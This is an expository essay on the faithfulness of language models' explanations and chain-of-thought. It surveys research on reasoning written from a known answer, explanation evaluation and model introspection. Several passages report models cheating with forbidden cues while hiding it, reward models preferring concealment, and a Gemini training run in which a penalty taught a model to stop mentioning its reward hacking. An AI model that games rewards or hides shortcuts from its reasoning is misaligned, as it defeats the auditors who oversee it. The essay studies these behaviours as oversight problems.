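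There is a strong theoretical case for the third step. Suppose a model's answer is simply whatever its reasoning ends with, so that P(A | Q, R) is 1 if R ends in A and 0 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) / P(A | Q) if R ends in A, and 0 otherwise

The second line also describes what remains if the model reasons forward many times and someone discards every attempt that didn't reach A. Reasoning sampled exactly from the model's own P(R | Q, A) would therefore have the same distribution as the forward reasoning that reaches A, so nobody could tell the two apart from the text.

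Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, show that P(R | Q, A) is also the right distribution to train on when the goal is to raise the model's log-probability of a correct answer. Training should make reasoning from this distribution more probable when the model sees only the question.

The difficulty is getting the samples. Discarding failures takes 1 / P(A | Q) attempts on average for each success, which is a thousand attempts if the model succeeds once in a thousand. Showing the model the answer would produce usable reasoning much sooner, but from some other distribution, q(R | Q, A). A developer can correct for the difference by giving each piece of reasoning the weight

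w(R) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / q(R | Q, A)

Suppose a model has two ways to reach the right answer, 9 hours, to Korman's firefighters' problem, and its other attempts fail. The figures are made up.

| Reasoning that ends in 9 | Share of all forward attempts | Share of successful forward attempts | Share when the model sees the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 6,300 / 700 | 8% | 80% | 30% | 0.267 |
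| Asserts that 9 is obviously right | 2% | 20% | 70% | 0.029 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 8% and 2%, which restores the original four-to-one ratio. The bare assertions remain because the model sometimes makes them without seeing the answer.

STaR doesn't apply this weight. TRICE, a method from Phan and colleagues, stores one piece of reasoning per question. It uses reasoning written from the answer only as a starting point, and replaces the stored reasoning whenever the model reaches the correct answer without being shown it.

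Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Token Rationality Optimization*, avoid training on such reasoning altogether. Their model reasons forward, and a program keeps the successful attempts. At each position in these attempts, the method samples several possible next tokens and compares the probability of each with and without the answer in the prompt:

wₜ = P(rₜ | Q and A in the prompt, earlier tokens) / P(rₜ | Q, earlier tokens)

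If putting the answer in the prompt were exact sampling, a ratio of two would mean that the token had doubled the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Training strengthens tokens with high ratios the most. This training raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems from 32.9% to 39.6%, while GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, raised it to 36.2%. A model that can see the answer may therefore be useful for scoring reasoning even if it isn't good at writing it.

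### Would an exact sample explain the decision?

A system could give its answer first and then sample its explanation exactly from P(R | Q, A). Its explanations would look just like forward reasoning, but they wouldn't be evidence about what happened in a particular run.

Suppose the model in the table has answered 9, and a sampler given only the question and the answer writes the explanation. The sampler describes the calculation 80% of the time whether the model worked out 6,300 / 700 or merely asserted 9, so the likelihood ratio is one. The explanation matches what the model did in 68% of runs (0.8² + 0.2²), but only because one route is much more common than the other. Many such samples would give useful information about how the model usually reaches 9, but they wouldn't show how it did so in this run.

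The model's forward reasoning may misdescribe the computation behind the answer, as when a model uses a hint without mentioning it. An exact sampler would reproduce those omissions at the same rate.

Prompting with the answer only approximates exact sampling. Zhu and colleagues call it an "estimated" version of the true distribution, and they cap their ratios at 200 to limit the effect of unreliable estimates. Training can bring a generator closer to the true distribution. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained on 10,000 conversations to predict the reasoning that models of its family had written, given everything else in the conversation, including the answer. A judge model, GPT-6.1-SOL, estimated the probability that a piece of reasoning came from that family, averaging 0.66 for genuine reasoning and 0.54 for the generator's. Korman's inverse model, whose reasoning improved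 the original model on hard number puzzles, also learned from real attempts.

That is fairly close, but it measures how authentic the reasoning looks, not whether it is correct. The developers also use this generator to write reasoning for answers from a different "teacher" model, whose real reasoning they can't obtain. The result may be a good account of how a Qwen model could have reached the teacher's answer, but it doesn't show how the teacher reached it.

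### The same problems with the answer hidden

If prompting with the answer were exact sampling, successful reasoning would have the same distribution whether or not the model had seen the answer. Models trained on one kind of reasoning would differ from models trained on the other only by chance. Lee, Lee and colleagues compared such models in July 2026 in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*.

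Researchers gave Qwen3-8B maths problems with two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the right answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer, for the 935 problems that the model had solved with both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of reasoning, using the same procedure.

| Test | Accuracy after training on reasoning written without the answer | Accuracy after training on reasoning written to reach the answer |
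|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school problems | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva, graduate-level science | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME, very hard competition problems | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on reasoning written without the answer left its accuracy unchanged, while training on reasoning written to reach the answer lowered it considerably. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but the gap between the two kinds of training was at least 26.7 points in each of three runs.

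A program that checks final answers can't detect the problem, because all the reasoning in both sets ends with the correct answer. Qwen3-8B stated the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 47.4% of the time when it could see the answer, compared with 26.6% when it couldn't. The model trained on the reasoning written with the answer visible also stated its own answers early more often, even though it hadn't been shown an answer. It failed to give an answer within the token limit on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. Lee and colleagues think it had learned to argue towards an answer it already knew instead of searching for one.

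A model trained only on the 438 pieces of reasoning that stated the answer early scored 64.2% on MATH-500. The score rose to 88.8% when the line that first stated the answer was deleted from each piece before training. Training on reasoning about the same problems written without access to the answer gave 94.0%.

Seeing the answer did much less harm than being told to reach it. The researchers kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction:

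| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that reaches this answer | 78.9% |
| Derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

This may matter for explanations as well as training data, because a user who asks "why did you pick B?" is asking for an argument that ends in B.

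The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across the eight models that Lee and colleagues compared. It tended to be larger in models whose answers moved further forward when the models were shown them (a correlation of 0.96). The researchers excluded another model, Phi-4-reasoning, because training on either kind of reasoning left its accuracy below 5%. Scores fell by about nine points on programming tasks but did not clearly fall on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

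These results are compatible with STaR's gains. Zelikman and colleagues saw their clearest benefit on a full benchmark with multiple-choice questions, and they started with a much weaker model, GPT-J. Its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers was below 1%, and one round of training with hints raised that to 32%. When Lee and colleagues imitated STaR by showing the answer only for failed problems, the extra reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.0 points compared with leaving those problems out. For a weaker DeepSeek model, the drop was 1.5 points, but its accuracy still rose from 79.6% to 90.7% overall.

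### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested whether telling a model not to use a visible answer prevents the answer from distorting its reasoning. The answers were complete replies to users' requests, so the model had much more to copy into its reasoning than it would from a single number. The researchers measured in three ways how much the reasoning depended on the reply.

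**Lexical anchoring** measures how much of the reply's wording appears in the reasoning:

Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) / Σ idf(w) × count of w in A

The sums cover the meaningful words in the reply that aren't already in the question, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight.

**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much more predictable each token of the reasoning becomes when the model can see the reply:

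(1/n) × Σ [H(next token | Q, earlier tokens) − H(next token | Q, A, earlier tokens)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and H is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible.

**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much easier the reply is to predict from the reasoning:

[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q), limited to the range from 0 to 1

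where ℓ is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens. If reading the reasoning raises ℓ from −2 to −0.5, the score is 0.75.

A sound derivation should make its conclusion easier to predict, and even exact sampling from P(R | Q, A) would usually produce some trajectory anchoring, so the goal isn't a score of zero. Peng and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores using two reference points: reasoning written without the reply, and a copy of the reply.

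| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told the same more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| With an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced copying but made the reasoning depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, which they can only obey by keeping the bear in mind. This mechanism is a guess, because the scores show that the answer made the next token more predictable, but not that the model was checking its words against the answer.

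Their own remedy splits the task into two stages. The model first writes a "skeleton", a list of steps with labels such as plan, retrieve, infer and backtrack. Each step has a short description that leaves out specific results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then follows the skeleton to write the full reasoning. All three scores fell, even though the model could see the reply at both stages.

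Qwen3-8B also scored higher on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on the new reasoning (56.3) than after training on ordinary reasoning written with the reply in view (50.8). A version that used a specially trained skeleton writer reached 59.5.

The remedy prevented less than a third of the loss on hard maths. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before training, 33.3% after training on the ordinary reasoning, and 44.2% after training on the best skeleton version. The training data contained little comparable maths, though, so the visible replies may have caused only part of the loss.

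Lee and colleagues also told a model to reveal the answer only at the end, and this undid most of the damage. Unlike Peng and colleagues' instruction, theirs told the model to derive the answer from scratch. Their answers were also short mathematical results, so the model had less to borrow from them. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the instruction to hide the answer raised Qwen3-8B's score from 50.8 to 51.5 on ArenaHard but lowered it from 38.2 to 35.5 on a test of longer conversations.

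### Are the steps correct?

Reasoning can also reach a known answer when some of its steps are false or missing. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* examines this with HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. For example, to say where the director of a film was born, a model must identify the director and then find that person's birthplace. Both datasets include reference reasoning that can be compared with the model's steps.

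Models that received the correct answer and had to explain it often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions they could answer correctly without help. They left out key facts, followed faulty lines of reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving them the supporting evidence as well as the answer helped substantially on HotpotQA, but it helped less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

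A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since a question can have more than one sound derivation. But omitted facts and faulty reasoning are a more basic problem than dependence on the answer, because an explanation with these faults may not even support the answer. Evidently, a model can know the answer, and even be able to find it unaided, without being able to reconstruct the argument for it.

### Rewarding explanations that read well

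Developers also train models by rewarding whole responses. In preference training, a reward model scores responses roughly as a human judge would, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model's input includes the explanation but no record of what caused the answer.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks in which an honest explanation could reveal that the model had disobeyed an instruction. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B was told to solve maths problems without using their solutions, which were in a "math book" in the prompt. In the second, it was told to choose "his" or "her", without relying on stereotypes about professions, to fill the gap in sentences such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service and products".

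The researchers first used the reward model only to choose among responses, without any training. Picking the best of 16 responses raised accuracy with the math book from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Not all of the extra accuracy came from cheating, because choosing this way also improved accuracy when the solution was missing, and the advantage of having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0. The evidence is clearer in the pronoun task, where picking the best of 16 increased the effect of the profession on the share of stereotyped answers from 7.6 points to 20.9, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

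Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked highest and lowest. As a remedy, they also tried giving the reward model evidence about causes. For each response, they replaced the forbidden cue and ran the prompt again, swapping the solution in the math book for an unrelated one or the profession for "person." If the answer changed, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before scoring it.

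One version added the sentence whenever the two answers differed. A stricter version added it only when the cue favoured the original answer and not the new one. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer without admitting the cue's influence, and gave a different answer when the cue was removed.

| Training, with the larger of two reward models | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
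| Ordinary preference training | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Added sentence whenever the answers differed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Added sentence only for cued answers | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The remedy worked well for pronouns but made little difference in maths, where the simpler version did slightly worse than ordinary training. With a smaller reward model, ordinary training barely changed either rate, but the stricter remedy lowered them to 22.8% and 7.4%.

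The researchers added the sentence whether or not the explanation had already admitted using the cue. This removes the advantage of hiding the cue but gives the model little reason to mention it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model using the cue less. Developers must also know which cue to look for and how to remove it, which is much easier in a constructed task than in ordinary use.

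Other evaluators may have similar preferences. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), GPT-4o acted as a reward model and, 63% to 71% of the time, preferred responses that hid a cue's influence. The rate depended on which reasoning model had written the responses. Some prompts told the reasoning model not to let the cue sway it, so admitting the influence would have looked like disobedience. But GPT-4o also strongly preferred the unfaithful responses for two cues without that instruction.

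### Penalising what a model admits

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more direct example from Google. In a small training run, a penalty intended to stop a model from reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any released model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty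 caused the drop in mentions, although it involves only two runs.

The change makes the reasoning less useful to an auditor. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% estimate that a solution is a hack, and that the reasoning never mentions hacking unless the model hacked. At the start of training, reasoning that doesn't mention hacking lowers the estimate to 10%. By the end, the same omission lowers it only to 27%.

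Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This avoids giving the model a direct incentive to hide shortcuts, but the reasoning may still not affect the answer. Yu and colleagues found this when they rewarded only correct answers.

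## Can an explanation written after the decision ever pass the test?

An explanation written after a decision passes the likelihood-ratio test if a different cause would probably have led the model to write something else. Experiments are needed to show whether such explanations pass, and researchers disagree about how much trust even good results would justify.

### Three positions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong about a tenth of the decisions, the reader can't tell which ones. For important decisions, Rudin would use a model simple enough to read, such as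 a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. The explanation is then the set of rules that produces the decision.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, treat what a model says about itself as testimony. They want this testimony to be accurate, meaning that it matches how the model behaves, and grounded, meaning that the process it describes gave rise to it. People trust a weather forecaster whose earlier forecasts came true, without knowing how the forecaster thinks. On this view, a model's explanations could likewise earn as much trust as their record supports.

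Jacovi and Goldberg hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. They propose measuring it for a particular model, task and kind of input, then asking whether it is high enough for the intended use. Explanations that are right 90% of the time might be good enough for a developer hunting for bugs but not for a judge.

Rudin's argument is strongest where a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one. Nobody has a short list of rules that can review code or answer medical questions in plain language. Making a language model write its reasons first wouldn't satisfy Rudin either, because the written steps may have little influence on the answer, so for such systems the practical question is how good the record is.

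### Predicting a model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the record with a score called normalized simulatability gain. For a model that diagnoses heart disease, it works like this:

1. The model reads a patient's description, gives a diagnosis and explains it.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two characteristics, such as age and cholesterol.
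3. A second model, the predictor, guesses the first model's diagnosis for the new patient. It knows the original patient and diagnosis, and guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model diagnoses the new patient, which settles whether the guesses were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

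Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 7.4 points out of a possible 26, or 28%. Hase and colleagues had to correct for explanations that reveal the answer, but here the predictor always knows the original answer, so an explanation gets no credit for repeating it.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model had a positive score, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the results are below.

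| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain | Cases where all five predictors guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

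Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in the last column "highly misleading". In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men again. "Highly misleading" is a little harsh as a general description, because some predictors might have guessed wrong without the explanation too.

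The gains behind these averages varied widely by subject. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B's moral dilemmas it was −30.4%, so the predictors would have done better without the explanations.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 points, but raised that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash by only 4.8. Part of Qwen3-32B's gain came from cases where the first model's answer had stayed the same, in which it wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Almost any confident defence of the original answer might have reduced that error.

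Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. Their main results combine the two orders, so they do not cleanly measure explanations written after the answer.

### Order and length

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models, with the explanation either before or after the answer. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention the word more often when it changed the answer. The later version of this study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs*, found no advantage in explaining first.

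The researchers also asked for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Larger models did better on the test, but length accounted for many of the other differences, because a longer explanation mentions more words, whether or not they mattered.

Suppose a short explanation mentions 40% of the words that changed the answer and 10% of those that didn't. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a longer explanation mentions 70% and 40%, the ratio falls to 1.75, so a mention is weaker evidence that the word mattered. An omission becomes stronger evidence that the word didn't matter, because the longer explanation omits such words twice as often as words that did matter, compared with 1.5 times as often for the short one. The short explanation is therefore more useful for identifying what caused the answer, and the long one for ruling something out.

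### Could another model have written it?

An explanation can help with prediction simply because it is a sensible argument about heart disease. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help for any other reason by replacing each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same question.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Difference, in points |
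|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so a reader could learn most of what these explanations offer from an outsider with no information about how the first model decided.

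Mayne and colleagues read the remaining few points as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that outsiders can't get. A more ordinary possibility is that the points reflect differences in how models weigh the same facts, since each outside model was explaining its own answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a mixture of pay, rank, age and education. A model that generally gives weight to time at the company will mention it in explanations and respond to it in new cases, whether or not it has access to how it made this particular prediction. In an online summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues allow that models may have learned facts about themselves in training.

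A stricter comparison gives the outsider the same evidence about the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, first collected thousands of odd replies from language models and edited the prompts to find what had triggered them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, evidently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

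They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a reply. Each model trained on cases about itself and, separately, on cases about the other model. Neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. They also trained a model to write explanations in its own words. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their specific claims about what would change the reply were often wrong.

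Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got the opposite result from a similar comparison. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when the hints were removed. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these results predicted the outcome exactly 83.4% of the time, and a Llama model with the same training did so 58.1% of the time. In a second task, the researchers replaced part of Qwen's internal activity and asked what Qwen would then answer. The trained copy was right 64.0% of the time and the Llama model 54.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9% on the first task and 5.0% on the second.

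The two studies used closely related models, so the tasks may account for the disagreement. A copy of Qwen can reproduce Qwen's output without a hint by answering the question with the hint removed, and Llama can't do this for it. That would be a real advantage, but it is closer to repeating the decision than to retrieving its cause. This method is much harder to use for predicting how a different function name would affect a reply to a long prompt.

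A model can appear to have self-knowledge on a task that an outsider does just as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and another model reading the sentence could guess the temperature just as accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tests in which models predict labels calculated from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

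### Preferences that researchers installed

The best way to check a report about a cause is to put the cause there. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

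score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the attributes, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are random weights between −100 and 100. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense couldn't reveal his preferences.

After training, the researchers used a new set of choices from each model to estimate how heavily it was weighting each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and reported weights, where 1 would be a perfect match.

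| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because no conversation contained both. The first row shows that an outsider with the same general knowledge would do barely better than chance. The further training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had installed, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

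This is the strongest evidence for the testimony view, since the reports clearly depended on which preferences the researchers had installed. But it concerns a standing preference, and a hiring model that usually favors applicants with certificates can still reject a particular applicant for another reason. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose low ceilings may have separately taught them to describe themselves as preferring low ceilings.

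Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internals they could inspect. Small models learned to make the right choices but not to report why. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reports arrived late:

| Point in training | Match between choices and installed preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

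Between these two points, the model's explanations went from nearly useless to fairly reliable, but an auditor who watched only its choices would have seen a modest improvement. A track record from one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

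They also built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. For each model, they measured which trained components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. This suggests that the accurate models used the same stored preference for both tasks, which is some evidence of grounding. But the accurate models all came from a later point in training than the inaccurate ones, so something else that changed in between could have affected the overlap.

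### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) steered Claude by adding its internal pattern for a concept while it answered a question, a method called concept injection. Claude Opus 4.1 was told that someone might inject thoughts and was asked whether it noticed one. It detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In one example, Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude reported something related to loudness or shouting.

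In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but planted an unrelated word, "bread", as Claude's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but injected the concept of bread into Claude's activity before the planted word. Claude became more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the planted word didn't have a similar effect.

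In that reply, Claude's claim to have meant the word deserves more trust than the reason it gave. The claim depended on Claude's earlier internal state, as grounding requires. Claude invented the reason, much as people invent reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, since the word had come to mind only because Lindsey put it there. Evidently, part of an explanation can depend on a fact about the decision while the rest is made up and stated just as confidently.

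Other researchers have since partly reproduced the detection of injected concepts in models with downloadable weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With injections at the most favourable layer, Qwen reported a thought 53.9% of the time and Llama 31.7%, and neither did so in 80 trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual without knowing what it is, then fill in a likely word.

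Injection also made Qwen answer yes to some strange questions. In one setting where detection worked well, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. But it reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the whole effect.

Wording also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy at detecting injections from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model.

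Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding trials in which the prompt pushed them towards a concept without any change to their internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. They may have been reacting to anything odd, wherever it came from. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

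### Checking one rejection

These experiments suggest three checks for an explanation such as the hiring model's "we rejected you because the certificate is missing":

- When the answer stays the same but the cause changes, does the explanation change too?
- Could an outsider who knew only the question and the answer have written it?
- Does the record cover cases like this one?

For the first check, an auditor could collect past rejections of applicants who lacked the certificate and came from the suspect postcode. The auditor adds the certificate to each file and runs the model again several times, then does the same with a different postcode instead. (Ferreira and colleagues used this type of comparison to give their reward model evidence about causes.) The auditor keeps 200 cases in which only the certificate reversed the rejection and 200 in which only the postcode did. All 400 have the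 same answer and both possible reasons in the file. The auditor then counts how often the model's original explanation cited the certificate.

In the second check, another model receives the same files, is told that the applicant was rejected, and has to explain why. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Who explains the rejection | Cites the certificate when it decided the case | Cites the certificate when the postcode decided the case | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the certificate, from even odds |
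|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring model | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| An outside model | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 56% |

The outside model does slightly better than chance because the files contain clues. Perhaps the certificate decides more cases when the job legally requires it. Some of the hiring model's ratio of four could come from the same clues, but most of it can't, so its explanations contain information about the cause that the file and the verdict don't reveal. If both models had a ratio of 1.25, the auditor would learn nothing from the hiring model that the outside model couldn't have supplied.

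The auditor could remove the clues altogether by training two copies of the hiring model, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their characters, one to give weight to certificates and the other to postcodes. When both reject the same file, an outsider can't tell the rejections apart. But this tests only the copies, and the original model's explanations may be less accurate than theirs.

The third check is the easiest to forget. If the 400 cases all involved nurses and this applicant is a driver, the ratio of four may not apply, just as a good record on diabetes would have been a poor guide to moral dilemmas. A new version of the model needs a new record, and so does a new suspected cause, such as a gap in employment.

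If the auditor can add the certificate to this applicant's file and see whether the decision changes, the result is better evidence than an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation of a single odd reply, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs about one or two dollars. Explanations are more useful for suggesting what to test. They might also matter where no clean test exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a good record on checkable cases would justify some extra trust in these cases, but nobody can confirm that the record carries over.

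### Predicting without knowing the cause

A model's explanation can let people predict its behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and anyone who followed that description could have predicted its answer to every sum it got right. The description would get a perfect score for simulatability, although Anthropic's researchers found a different calculation inside the model.

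The same can happen with features of the input. Suppose the hiring model penalises long commutes but explains a rejection by citing the postcode. In real applications the two nearly always change together, so the explanation would predict most of the model's other decisions. It would fail for an applicant in the same postcode who works from home. Mayne and colleagues take their comparison cases from real data to keep them realistic, but such features tend to change together in realistic cases, so separating them requires constructing an unusual applicant.

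*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the further difficulty that an observer may predict the model's behavior from general knowledge instead of from the explanation. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation addresses much of this problem. But the comparison can't show that a helpful explanation came from the decision it describes, because a good description of the model's habits would help just as much.

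How much this matters depends on who is asking, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect. The rejected applicant mostly wants to know whether getting the certificate would change the result. An explanation with a good record of predicting that is useful even if it misdescribes the computation. An engineer who wants to stop the model from penalising postcodes needs to know what the model is responding to. Otherwise, the engineer could remove the postcode from every file and the model could still reject the same people because of their commutes.
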